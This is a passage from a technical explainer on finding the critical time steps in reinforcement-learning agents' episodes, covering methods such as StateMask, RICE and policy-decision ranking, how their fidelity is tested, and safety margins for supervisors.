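$$\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

If the right move always saves the ball and the wrong one never does, x₁ and x₂ are equal in every recording. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict the result perfectly, even if one of them is 0. If the right move sometimes fails, only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 predict perfectly, so the frame that shows the outcome gets all the weight. Yet of the agent's actions in the two frames, only the first can change the result. More recordings of the same kind would not correct the weights.

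The Deep State Identifier keeps its mask small, which favors a single frame that reveals the result. The third term in its loss counteracts this by penalizing the detector for leaving out other informative frames, but the penalty applies whether those frames show a cause or a consequence.

RUDDER deals better with this example, because the prediction has already fallen by the time the ball is past the paddle. But its scores also include luck. If the predictions are perfect, there is no discounting and the only reward comes at the end, the contribution of step t splits into two parts:

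$$\big[Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-V^\pi(s_t)\big]+\big[V^\pi(s_t)-Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]$$

The first bracket compares the chosen action with the policy's average. The second is the effect of chance since the previous action, such as an unexpected shot from the opponent. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, the expected return already includes the effect of its mistakes, so the first bracket is always zero and the whole contribution comes from chance.

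Episodes provide better evidence when the agent varies its actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, with an ideal redistribution, the average contributions of different actions in the same state differ by exactly as much as their action values. These averages can be used to compare actions, but the comparison requires many visits to similar states and gives little information about a single episode.

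Recordings of a very good agent have the opposite problem. Suppose a Pong agent always returns the first serve. That step is critical because a random action could lose the point, but no recording shows what happens after a mistake. Nothing in the recordings would lead a model to give this step weight, and AIRS's filter is designed to remove states that appear in most episodes and don't correlate with the result. Clifford and colleagues noticed a similar limit when they ranked whole trajectories. A fully trained agent's trajectories were nearly identical in quality, so comparing them explained little.

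An analyst who can rerun the episode can test a suspected cause directly. In a simulated attack on a computer network, AIRS highlighted a step in the middle of a failed run. Yu and colleagues replayed the run up to that point, replaced the next action with a random one and let the agent continue. The agent then took over the whole network.

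## What does replacing an agent's actions reveal about which decisions matter?

The replay that confirmed AIRS's diagnosis replaced one action at one step. Repeating this test at every step would be very slow. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each step is tested with 100 replays that last 500 steps on average, the agent would play 50 million steps to explain one episode. Replacing one action at a time also misses decisions that matter only in combination, and 1,000 steps have 2^1000 possible combinations, too many to test.

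There are two ways around this. One is to replace actions in random groups of states, then work out which replacements did harm. The other is to train a second neural network to find the states where replacements do no harm. Both methods change what the agent does and observe the result, so they can distinguish frames that determine the outcome from frames that only reveal it. But they need an environment in which the agent can play many more episodes.

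### Borrowing from software testing

Programmers have a similar problem when a large program fails some of its tests and they have to find the faulty line. Spectrum-based fault localization records which lines ran in each test and whether the test passed. A line that ran in most of the failed tests and few of the passed ones is suspicious.

Pouget, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, apply this technique to agents. States take the place of lines of code, and the "fault" is a default action that replaces the policy's own choice. In their main experiments, the default was to repeat the previous action. The method works like this:

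1. The user chooses a default action and a pass condition, such as a minimum reward.
2. The agent plays an episode. When it reaches a state for the first time, a random draw decides whether it will take the default action there for the rest of the episode. The probability of this was 0.2 in most of the experiments.
3. The episode passes or fails.
4. After many episodes, the algorithm counts passes and failures for each state, separately for episodes with the default action there and episodes with the policy's action. It ignores episodes that never reached the state.
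5. A formula turns the four counts into a score.

The counts are only useful if the same state comes up repeatedly, which rarely happens with raw Atari screens. Pouget and colleagues therefore shrink each screen to 18 by 14 pixels in a few shades of gray and treat screens that then look identical as one state.

They try four formulas from software testing. One of them, called Ochiai, is

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{f_d}{\sqrt{(f_d+f_\pi)(f_d+p_d)}}$$

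Here f_d and p_d are the failed and passed episodes in which the agent took the default action in state s, and f_π and p_π are those in which it followed its policy there. The paper's definitions reverse these labels, which would give the most important states the lowest scores.

Suppose the agent reaches each of three states in Pong in 20 episodes, and takes the default action there in ten of them:

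| | Ball arriving | Ball flying away | Ball past the paddle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default action: failed, passed | 8, 2 | 5, 5 | 9, 1 |
| Policy's action: failed, passed | 2, 8 | 5, 5 | 9, 1 |
| Ochiai | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Tarantula | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wong-II | 6 | 0 | 8 |

For the first state, the Ochiai score is 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8. Tarantula, another of the four formulas, compares the share of failed episodes that had the default action with the share of passed episodes that did. Wong-II is f_d − p_d.

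In these invented counts, the default action raises the failure rate from 20% to 80% when the ball is arriving and makes no difference in the other two states. Because the action was chosen at random, this difference is evidence that the default action causes failures. But not all the formulas use this evidence well. Wong-II ranks the lost position first because most episodes that reach it fail whatever the agent does. Ochiai ranks it above the harmless state for the same reason. Only Tarantula gives the lost position and the harmless state the same score.

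The method can also miss important states because of its pass condition. Pouget and colleagues set the required reward so that passes and failures were roughly balanced. They note that a state will look unimportant if it matters only after the agent has reached that reward.

### How many decisions does an agent need to make?

To test the rankings, Pouget and colleagues built pruned policies, which follow the original policy in the highest-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They added states back in order of rank until the agent recovered 90% of its original performance. In Atari games, they measured performance as the improvement over a random player's score.

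| Task | States restored | Steps at which the original policy acted | States restored with a random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 65% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 79% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 100% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 98% | 99% |

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, repeating the previous action was good enough at almost four out of five steps. The two middle columns can differ a lot because an agent visits some states far more often than others. In Demon Attack, an Atari shooting game, restoring the original policy's actions in a fifth of the states meant that the agent followed that policy at nearly every step.

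Demon Attack is more typical of the Atari results than Pong. Pruned policies recovered 90% of the original performance in 17 of the 23 games, but in 13 of those they used the original policy's action at more than 80% of steps. In the other six games, they never reached 90%. The main obstacle was the ranking's coverage, since pruned policies take the default action in any unranked state. In Boxing, 75% of the states the agent visited were unranked.

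The figures also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they use whichever of the four formulas did best at each point. They still show that the rankings are informative, since using a random ranking usually meant restoring far more states.

The most common states were often not the most important. In CartPole, the pole is usually near the center, but the highest scores went to states in which it was close to falling. Pouget and colleagues compared a fully trained agent with one they had stopped training early, which earned about half the reward. The two agents chose the same action in about 80% of the highest-scoring tenth of states, compared with about 64% of states overall. Pouget and colleagues suggest that agents learn the most important decisions first.

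All of these results depend on the default action. In a grid world, turns scored higher than steps along a straight corridor, as expected when the default is to repeat the previous action, because replacing a step forward with another step forward changes nothing. When Pouget and colleagues used random actions as the default instead, the original policy had to act at 96% of steps in Pong, up from 42%, and at 61% in CartPole, up from 22%. They conclude that the choice of default does not affect their overall findings, but it does affect how many of an agent's decisions look necessary.

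### Learning where random actions do no harm

A neural network does not need to count identical states, because it can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains such a network, called a state mask, to decide when to replace an agent's action with a random one. At each step, the mask outputs m_t = 0 to keep the agent's action or m_t = 1 to replace it.

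Let m_θ(s) be the probability that the mask replaces the action in state s, where θ stands for the network's weights. The masked agent then follows the policy

$$\pi_\theta(a|s)=\big(1-m_\theta(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)+m_\theta(s)\,u(a|s)$$

where u picks actions at random. In StateMask, the random action always differs from the one it replaces. The importance score of a state is 1 − m_θ(s), the probability that the mask leaves the agent alone.

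Cheng and colleagues leave the original agent unchanged and treat it as part of the environment, so the mask is a second reinforcement learning agent with only two actions. They need access to the action the original agent would take in each state, but not to its value estimates or network weights.

Write J(π) for the agent's expected return over a whole episode. The mask's goal is to replace actions while keeping that return the same:

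$$\min_\theta\;\big|J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi)\big|$$

A mask that never replaces an action meets this goal trivially because it leaves the return unchanged, but it also gives every state the maximum importance score. Cheng and colleagues therefore require the average masking rate to be at least some constant between 0 and 1. The mask then has to replace some actions, and it can keep the return unchanged by choosing steps where the action doesn't matter, or steps whose effects cancel out.

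The training objective includes this requirement as a bonus equal to the average masking probability times a weight w. Cheng and colleagues set w to zero in five of the ten games they tested, so in those games nothing in the objective ruled out the trivial solution. They found that fidelity scores in Pong and in a simulated robot game changed little as they varied w between 0 and 0.01. A positive weight mainly increased the share of steps that the mask replaced.

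### Avoiding oscillation

The absolute value in the objective makes training awkward. An obvious approach is to compare the two returns after each update, then raise or lower the masked agent's return to match the original, but the mask could oscillate without ever settling. For example, if the original return is 0.90 and the masked agent earns 0.88, one update might overshoot to 0.93, and the next might push the return back down to 0.87.

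Cheng and colleagues instead look for updates that cannot widen the gap. If J_old is the masked agent's return before an update and J_new its return afterwards, the gap cannot grow as long as

$$J_{\text{old}}\le J_{\text{new}}\le 2J(\pi)-J_{\text{old}}$$

The upper limit is as far above the original return as J_old is below it. If the original return is 0.90 and the masked return is 0.80, any new return between 0.80 and 1.00 is at least as close to 0.90 as 0.80 is.

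The new return is unknown until the new mask has played, so training uses a surrogate objective, a prediction based on episodes played with the old mask:

$$L(\theta)=J_{\text{old}}+\sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_{m\in\{0,1\}}p_\theta(m|s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,m)$$

Here d_old(s) measures how often the old masked agent visits state s, with later visits discounted, and p_θ(m|s) is the probability that the new mask makes choice m in that state. The advantage A_old(s, m) is how much better or worse choice m is than the old mask's average behavior in s. The prediction is reliable only if the new mask behaves much like the old one. An earlier theorem bounds the error by a constant times the largest KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the two masks in any state.

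The mask is then trained to make L(θ) as large as possible without letting it pass the upper limit, while staying close to the old mask. A multiplier λ enforces the limit. It starts at zero and rises whenever the predicted return is too high. The training loop is:

1. Run the original agent 500 times and average its returns to estimate J(π).
2. Play with the current mask, recording each state, masking decision and reward.
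3. Estimate the advantage of masking and of not masking in the states visited.
4. Update the mask with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change a policy. If λ is below 1, the update raises the return. If λ is above 1, it lowers the return. The masking bonus applies in both cases.
5. Update λ, and go back to step 2.

The mathematical guarantee does not fully cover this loop. If the masked agent already earns more than the original, J_old is above the upper limit and no new return can satisfy both inequalities. The theorem then no longer applies, although the loop can still recover because λ rises until the updates change direction. The training program also replaces the strict bound on KL divergence with PPO's approximate one. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the gap still shrank steadily in all ten games until training converged.

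### How much did the return change?

Cheng and colleagues measured the relative value error, the gap between the two returns divided by the size of the original return. It averaged 5.17% over the ten games, with a maximum of 14.98%. The last column below shows the gap in units of reward, calculated by multiplying each error by the original return.

| Game | Original return | Relative error | Change in return |
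| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40% | 0.00 |
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89% | 0.00 |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09% | 0.02 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −0.13 | 2.58% | 0.00 |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56% | 8.0 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43% | 0.05 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 7.78% | 0.01 |
| Breakthrough | 0.98 | 11.02% | 0.11 |
| DouDizhu | 0.40 | 14.98% | 0.06 |

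The relative error was largest in DouDizhu, a three-player card game. But among the games that reward only the final result, the return itself changed most in Breakthrough, a board game in which players race to the far side.

A low error is good evidence only if the mask replaced many actions, since a mask that replaced none would have zero error. Cheng and colleagues plot the masking rate for only two of the ten games. Their stronger evidence is a separate fidelity test, in which StateMask's rankings beat those of EDGE and two value-based methods in every game.

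The rankings also look sensible. In Pong, frames scored highest when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle and lowest when it was flying away. In Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shootout between simulated robots, the shot scored high and the ball's flight toward the goal scored low. In a StarCraft II game that the agent won, the early decisions about what to build mattered most. The final steps scored low because the opponent's army was already gone, and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without further orders.

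Unlike fitting a model to recordings, training a mask gives no incentive to keep the agent's actions at steps that only reveal the result. A mask also accounts for the effect of repeated mistakes, which a value gap does not. In Pong, for example, the mask must leave the agent enough steps to get into position while the ball crosses the court, or the return will change.

### A simpler mask

*RICE*, whose main purpose is to retrain agents that have stopped improving, replaces StateMask's objective with a simpler one. Its mask maximizes the agent's return plus a bonus α for every action it replaces:

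$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(r_t+\alpha m_t)\Big]$$

Ordinary PPO can solve this without a multiplier or a comparison of the two returns. With the same number of training samples, it took 16.8% less time on average than StateMask. The bonus rules out the trivial solution, because a mask that never replaces an action receives no bonus.

Maximizing the return can safely replace keeping it unchanged only if masking can never increase the return. To guarantee this, *RICE* assumes that in every state, a random action is on average no better than following the agent's policy. That is, the true criticality of one random action, written c(s) here, is never negative.

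The proof uses a standard result that expresses the difference between two policies' returns in terms of their advantages. If the replacement action is uniformly random, it gives

$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi)=-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\theta}\big[m_\theta(s)\,c(s)\big]$$

where d_θ is the discounted distribution of states that the masked agent visits. If c(s) is never negative, the right-hand side is never positive. The masked agent can then do no better than the original, and the way to minimize the gap is to maximize its return.

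The equation also connects masks to the earlier methods. The loss from masking is a weighted average of the true criticality of one random action, over the states where the mask intervenes. *RICE* describes its mask as approximating the gap between the chosen action's value and the average value. This gap comes from trying the actions, so unlike the gaps that Huang and colleagues compute, it doesn't depend on the agent's own value estimates.

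However, a mask's scores are a cruder measure than the gap itself. The best mask replaces an action whenever the expected loss is less than the bonus, counting later bonuses as part of the return. With a bonus of 0.01, it should therefore keep the agent's action both in a state where a random action would lose 0.1 points and in one where it would lose 0.9. A fully trained mask could give both states an importance score close to 1.

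The bonus serves the same purpose as the penalty η in Jacq and colleagues' Lazy-MDPs, but the original agent's policy stays fixed while the mask trains, so the mask's scores describe that agent.

### When the agent makes mistakes

*RICE* defends its assumption by arguing that a trained policy should perform much better than a random one. That is a good argument about average performance, but the assumption covers every state. The flawed Pong agent in the earlier table violates it, with a true criticality of −0.95. An agent could make that mistake and still play far better than random overall.

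The two objectives treat such mistakes differently. Suppose an agent has an expected return of 0.5. In one state it makes a mistake, and a random action would raise its return by 0.2. In another it makes a good choice, and a random action would lower its return by 0.2. If the effects simply add up and α is 0.01, ignoring discounting, the possible masks compare as follows:

| States masked | Return | Gap from the original | Return plus bonus |
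| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mistake only | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Good choice only | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.52 |

The simpler objective masks the mistake, and so labels it unimportant. An analyst looking for the agent's errors would miss it.

StateMask's objective does not reward the improvement, but it fails here because the effects of the two states cancel out. Masking both leaves the return unchanged and makes the required masking rate easier to meet, so StateMask may mask both and identify neither as important. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss important states in this way. If the good choice were worth 0.3 instead, masking both would lower the return by 0.1, which would count in favor of leaving both unmasked.

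Cheng and colleagues tested a mask on four weak agents. The mask was much like the one in *RICE*, which maximizes the return plus a bonus for masking. Three of the agents came from halfway through training, and the fourth was the weakest of three available penalty kickers.

| Game | Original return | Error with StateMask | Error when maximizing return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 0.18 | 2.57% | 3.86% |
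| Kick-And-Defend | 0.09 | 5.34% | 7.53% |
| Connect 4 | 0.52 | 3.05% | 5.77% |
| Breakthrough | −0.39 | 12.89% | 28.57% |

The return-maximizing mask had a larger error in every game because the masked agent outperformed the original. Its rankings also had lower fidelity. In Pong and Kick-And-Defend, the errors were less than 0.01 in actual return under either method. The difference was substantial only in Breakthrough, where the error was about 0.11 for the return-maximizing mask and 0.05 for the other method.

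StateMask did pick out some clear errors by these weak agents. In a Connect 4 game that the agent lost, StateMask ranked its second-to-last move highest. After that move, the agent could no longer avoid defeat, but playing another column would have given it a chance to win. In Pong, the top-ranked frame showed the paddle moving too far up as the ball approached.

However, *RICE* found that its mask had about the same fidelity as StateMask in eight tasks, including simulated walking robots, driving and altering malware. These agents were also imperfect, since retraining could improve them, so the assumption may fail in some states without changing the overall ranking much. The simpler mask is a reasonable choice for a competent agent, but a poor one for finding states where the agent does worse than chance.

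### Masks for several agents

In games with several players, Cheng and colleagues train a separate mask for each agent they want to explain and keep the other players' policies fixed. In *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), each agent has its own mask and tells the others which states it has already explored, so that they can concentrate on different ones. The method trains the agents' policies at the same time as their masks, so it explains the new agents it produces rather than an existing agent that has to stay unchanged.

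The training objective pushes the average mask output toward 0.5. This prevents trivial masks but doesn't separate important states from unimportant ones, because a mask that outputs 0.5 everywhere meets that target perfectly. Separating them requires a further term that preserves the reward. In Pong, the "several agents" each play in their own copy of the game and share what they learn, so a football task in which three teammates attack a defender and a goalkeeper is a better test of whether the method can explain cooperation.

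Maliha and Hougen report that randomizing actions at the critical states their method identified reduced the reward by 15% to 16%, compared with about 12% for StateMask. They explain that a larger drop means a better explanation, but then describe their own drops, the largest in the comparison, as the smallest.

Other figures are also doubtful. The average reward in Pong is listed as 22.5, but nobody can win a standard game by more than 21 points. In Connect 4, the rewards listed for the four competing methods are 37.6, 36.2, 24.8 and 35.8. These are the same numbers that Cheng and colleagues reported as the methods' gains in winning rate when they retrained a weak agent in a different experiment. The results therefore don't establish that sharing information improves masks.

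### When either of two decisions would do

Replacing actions has a problem that better training cannot fix. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door at the end of a ten-step episode. It earns a reward of 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise. The agent passes one key at step 3 and another at step 7, and tries to pick up both, though either would open the door. A random action never picks up a key, and nothing else the agent does affects the reward.

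| Actions replaced | Return |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 |
| Step 3 | 1 |
| Step 7 | 1 |
| Steps 3 and 7 | 0 |

Tested one at a time, neither step is critical, because replacing either action alone costs nothing. Yet replacing both is fatal.

A mask can keep the agent's action at either step 3 or step 7 and replace the other nine. Both masks preserve the return and replace the same number of actions, so they score almost the same on the training objectives. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights could therefore rank different steps first, and both rankings would be correct.

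The best masks protect one of the two steps completely and give the other no importance, so training will not settle on a compromise. A mask that replaced each action half the time would replace both in a quarter of episodes, and the return would fall to 0.75.

If the mask's input includes whether the agent already holds a key, the mask may highlight neither step. It can replace the action at step 3, because the agent can still take the second key at step 7, and then keep the action at step 7 only if the agent has no key. In a recorded episode where the agent took the first key, step 3 scores low because a second key is available later, and step 7 scores low because the agent already has the first.

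Pouget and colleagues' random groups work better here, at least if the state doesn't show whether the agent has a key. With a replacement probability of 0.2, episodes with the default action at step 3 fail 20% of the time, because that is how often the agent also takes the default action at step 7. Episodes that follow the policy at step 3 never fail. The same is true with the steps reversed. In 100 typical episodes, each step would have an Ochiai score of about 0.45, compared with about 0.09 for a step that doesn't matter.

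The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, also treats the two steps equally. It averages each step's effect over all possible orders of replacement. Whichever of the two actions is replaced second causes the whole loss, so each step gets half. An exact calculation needs the return for every combination of replaced steps. These ten steps have 1,024 combinations, and a normal episode has far too many to compute.

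The most useful answer depends on the task. Either mask gives a short list of decisions that are enough for success. But someone trying to make the agent fail needs to know about both steps, because replacing only the action that one mask protects still leaves the return at 1.

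## How is a ranking of time steps tested?

Two methods can rank the steps of one episode differently, and researchers rarely have a correct ranking to check them against. They therefore test a ranking by making the agent act at random during the highest-ranked steps and measuring how much the reward changes. Cheng and colleagues describe this in their survey as the common way to measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation reflects the agent's real behavior.

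### Replaying an episode with random actions

An experimenter could simply edit the recorded actions. But Guo and colleagues point out that changing one action also changes the states and actions that follow, so the edited recording would show a game that could never have happened. Their fidelity test runs the game again instead:

1. Take the K highest-ranked steps of a recorded episode and find the longest unbroken run among them. Call its length l.
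2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Force the agent to act at random for l steps.
4. Let the agent finish the game with its own policy.
5. Subtract the new final reward from the original one to get the difference d.

If the ten highest-ranked steps are 12, 40 to 44, 71, 72, 90 and 95, the test replaces only the actions at steps 40 to 44. The fidelity score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

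where T is the length of the episode and d_max is the largest possible change in reward. A lower score is better. For StateMask, Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign so that a higher score is better, and *RICE* does the same. Here are three invented results for an episode of 100 steps:

| Steps replaced | Change in reward, as a share of the maximum | EDGE's score (lower is better) | *RICE*'s score (higher is better) |
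| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50% | −2.30 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 80% | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 10% | −2.30 | 2.30 |

Replacing 20 steps reduced the reward the most but earned the worst score. The score depends on the ratio of the share of the reward that changed to the share of steps replaced, which is 10 in the first and last rows but 4 in the middle one. This scoring makes sense for choosing a short clip for an analyst to watch, but less sense for finding everything that decided the game, since a single step with a small effect can score as well as a stretch whose replacement removed half the reward.

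The rule for choosing the run also affects the score. Twenty steps picked at random from an episode of 200 usually contain no run longer than two. If replacing those two steps changed the reward by just 10% of the maximum, the random ranking would also score −2.30. *RICE* avoids this problem by sliding a window of fixed width along the episode and choosing the position with the highest average importance. Every method then replaces the same number of steps, so only the change in reward affects how they compare.

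In a game that ends in a win or a loss, chance can decide whether a single replay changes the whole result or nothing. If nothing changes, the formula takes the logarithm of zero, which has no finite value, so the average over many episodes depends on how the software handles these cases.

The result can also change when the replaced actions didn't matter. Suppose the game or the agent's policy involves chance, and the agent wins 60% of the time from a point where its next actions don't matter. Two runs from that point will end differently 48% of the time. The test uses the absolute size of the change, so these differences don't cancel out over many episodes. Replaying the same stretch without random actions would show how much of the change is due to chance.

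### Which methods scored best?

Guo and colleagues ran the test on Pong, Kick-And-Defend and You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one simulated robot tries to run past another. They compared EDGE with four alternatives:

- RUDDER.
- A network with attention weights.
- Rationale Net, which selects part of its input and predicts from that part.
- Saliency scores computed from the gradients of a network that predicts the reward. They tried six versions and used the best.

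EDGE had the best fidelity in all three games at every K they tried. In CartPole and Pendulum, it was best in most settings.

A model can predict results well and still give a poor ranking. In Pong, the attention network and EDGE both predicted 99.9% of results correctly, but EDGE had better fidelity. Guo and colleagues also tested whether each explanation was faithful to its own prediction model. They kept only the top-ranked steps in the input and checked whether the model still predicted the right result. Some explanations did well on this test but poorly on the fidelity test, because they described the prediction model accurately but not the agent.

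Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask in ten games, with 500 trajectories for each agent. They set K to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps and repeated the tests with three random seeds. StateMask had the best score in every game at every K. Its lead over EDGE was especially large in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes.

They also compared StateMask with two value-based methods, which they call Value-max and LazyMDP. They cite Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS and the work of Huang and colleagues for Value-max, but Value-max scores a state by its value V(s), while both cited works use gaps between action values.

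In the earlier Pong example, V is 0.9 both when the ball is flying away and when it is arriving, so it cannot distinguish a harmless moment from a critical one. Cheng and colleagues also took the absolute value of the baselines' scores. In a game that pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the absolute value of V is highest when the result is almost certain. With accurate values, Value-max would therefore favor the moments when the agent's actions matter least.

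Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison earlier. They explain that a state's value measures the expected return, rather than how much the state contributed to the result. They left action values for later work.

StateMask's win over Value-max is therefore no evidence that it beats HIGHLIGHTS or Huang and colleagues' rule. Its win over LazyMDP is more informative, because that baseline uses the lazy gap, a measure closely related to Huang and colleagues' rule. However, some of the agents had no action values, so Cheng and colleagues had to approximate these values to compute the baseline, and errors in the approximation may have weakened it. The comparison also doesn't test the gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses.

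### The test is a small attack

In a fidelity test, the experimenter replaces an agent's actions for a short time, at a moment chosen from the ranking, and measures how much the reward drops. An attacker who could replace the agent's actions would do the same, with the number of replaced steps as the budget and the drop in reward as the damage. A ranking scores well if replacing the actions at a few steps reduces the reward a lot.

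Grushin and colleagues describe an older way of evaluating criticality scores that comes from research on attacks. The attacker disturbs what the agent sees at the highest-scoring steps, and the score counts as more accurate if the agent then earns less reward. Guo and colleagues' test replaces the disturbance with a random action, which takes much less computation.

Choosing explanation methods by their fidelity scores therefore means choosing the ones most useful to this kind of attacker. Careful design cannot remove the overlap, because a ranking that did not help locate the steps where random actions do damage would fail the test. A successful attack is also not independent evidence that a ranking is faithful. Cheng and colleagues used StateMask to attack agents and took the results as further evidence of its fidelity, but the attack, like the fidelity test, forced random actions at highly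 ranked steps, so it largely repeated that test.

Guo and colleagues' test replays the episode that the method has explained, while their attack applies the ranking to new episodes, which they note is the main difference between the two. A real attacker has to recognize the right moment while the game is still going on. A state mask can score each new state as it occurs, but the basic version of EDGE gives an attacker only step numbers.

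An attacker may also want something other than the most damage per step. For example, an attacker who needs the agent to lose outright might prefer the 20-step stretch in the table above, despite its worse score. If the attacker can only disturb the agent's observations, the damage also depends on how easily the agent is misled, which a fidelity test doesn't measure.

The likeness does not hold for episodes that the agent lost. Because the score ignores the sign of d, a method gets full credit for finding a stretch where random actions turn a defeat into a win. Such a stretch is useless to an attacker but useful to a developer looking for mistakes. Reporting the scores for won and lost episodes separately would show how much of a method's fidelity comes from finding good decisions and how much from finding bad ones.

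### Critical moments that a ranking leaves out

A ranking can give a high score to a time step that doesn't matter (a false positive) or a low score to one that does (a false negative). Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that the usual tests are likely to miss false negatives, because they replace actions only where the score is high.

Suppose an episode of 100 steps has two critical stretches, steps 20 to 24 and steps 70 to 74, and acting at random in either one loses half the maximum reward. One method ranks all ten of these steps at the top. Another ranks steps 20 to 24 at the top, fills the rest of its top ten with scattered, noncritical steps, and puts steps 70 to 74 at the bottom. The longest run of consecutive steps in each top ten is five steps long, so if the test replaces steps 20 to 24, both methods score −2.30. Guo and colleagues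 acknowledge that examining several stretches instead of one could improve their test.

Reversing the test can reveal some of these omissions. In the version that Cheng and colleagues describe, the experimenter disturbs the steps that a method calls unimportant and checks that the agent still performs well. A method that had ranked steps 70 to 74 at the bottom would fail. StateMask reports relative errors that test rankings in this way, and Pouget and colleagues do the same with pruned policies.

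However, replacing many actions together can hide their separate effects. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake and a good choice can cancel out in StateMask, and the same can happen in these tests. If both fall in the same stretch, the fidelity test does not count that stretch as important, and the reversed test does not reveal the error if a method has labeled it unimportant. Both tests measure only the combined effect, so neither can correct for this problem in StateMask.

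Testing each step separately avoids this cancellation. *TrajEvolve* (2026) does so for successful runs in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. It removes a step, replays the remaining actions and labels the step necessary if the task then fails. In one run, this showed that four actions had contributed nothing, although the environment had accepted all of them. The agent cannot respond to the change, as it can in Guo and colleagues' test, so the method may label a step necessary even if the agent could easily have recovered from its removal.

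When *TrajEvolve* tests a new step, it also leaves out the steps it has already found redundant. In the earlier example with two keys, it would therefore label the first key it tests as redundant and the other as necessary, so the labels depend on the order of testing. The method cannot test failed runs, because removing a step cannot make a task fail if it has already failed.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) ranks the steps in each whole trajectory of a language-model agent by score and by the measured effect of replaying them, then calculates how well the two rankings agree. A critical step with a low score therefore counts against the method. The paper repeats the calculation with random scores and with shuffled copies of the real scores to show how much agreement to expect by chance. The evidence is still limited, since the estimate for one of the language models uses only 21 trajectories.

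### Estimating true criticality

Grushin and colleagues provide the missing answer key by estimating true criticality, the expected loss from n random actions in a row. For a chosen moment, they do the following:

1. Run the agent normally from that moment and add up its discounted rewards.
2. Return to the same moment, force n random actions and let the agent continue with its policy.
3. Repeat step 2 many times with different random actions.
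4. Subtract the average reward in these trials from the reward in the normal run.

If the simulator cannot save and reload a state, researchers replay the episode from the beginning. If the game involves chance, they also repeat the normal run and average the results. Unlike the fidelity test, this test compares two averages and keeps the sign of the difference, so random variation cancels out as the number of trials grows.

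The runs don't need to continue to the end of the game, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. If rewards follow the same pattern throughout, stopping after h steps leaves out a fraction γ^h of the loss. With γ = 0.99 and h = 459, that is about 1%.

The number of trials needed depends on how much the losses vary. Grushin and colleagues run trials until they are 95% confident that the average loss is accurate to within 0.2 units of reward. If the losses have a standard deviation of 2, that takes about 385 trials.

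They then compared true criticality with a proxy score that the agent can compute immediately, the gap between the largest and smallest action values or log probabilities. They ran 1,000 episodes for each agent and, at one moment in each episode, measured the loss from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

Grushin and colleagues selected half of the moments in their sample at random and spread the other half across the range of proxy scores. Most moments have very low scores, so a purely random sample would contain few high-scoring ones. Spreading the whole sample evenly across the range would include few low-scoring moments, and could miss the false negatives among them.

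This test is more complete than replacing actions only at the top of a ranking, but it requires more computation. With 100 trials per measurement and 459 steps per trial, testing 1,000 moments at six values of n would take about 275 million simulated steps.

### Safety margins

A proxy score of 3 means little to a person supervising an agent. Grushin and colleagues convert it into a safety margin, the number of random actions that the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a limit ζ that the user chooses:

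$$s(t,\zeta)=\max\{n:\ c(t,n')\le\zeta\ \text{ for every } n'\le n\}$$

The condition covers every smaller number of actions because the loss doesn't always grow with n. An imperfect agent might lose more from three random actions than from four.

Computing this exactly would again require simulation, so Grushin and colleagues build a lookup table in advance. For each proxy score and each n, they estimate a loss that true criticality stays below 95% of the time. Suppose that, at some proxy score, these estimates are:

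| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss not exceeded 95% of the time | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A user who can tolerate a loss of 1 gets a safety margin of 4. The margin drops to 2 for a limit of 0.5 and to 0 for a limit of 0.05. The true margin for a limit of 1 might be 5, 6 or 7, but the table has no entries for those numbers. Gaps in the table usually make the margin too cautious, though a dangerous value of n can also fall in a gap and be missed.

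Grushin and colleagues fitted the estimates to 760 moments and tested them on 200 others. The loss stayed below the estimated limit in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and n. The margins can be reliable even if the proxy is not, because when some moments with a given score are dangerous and others are harmless, the dangerous ones determine the estimate. However, a poor proxy produces small margins in many safe situations, so a supervisor gets unnecessary warnings.

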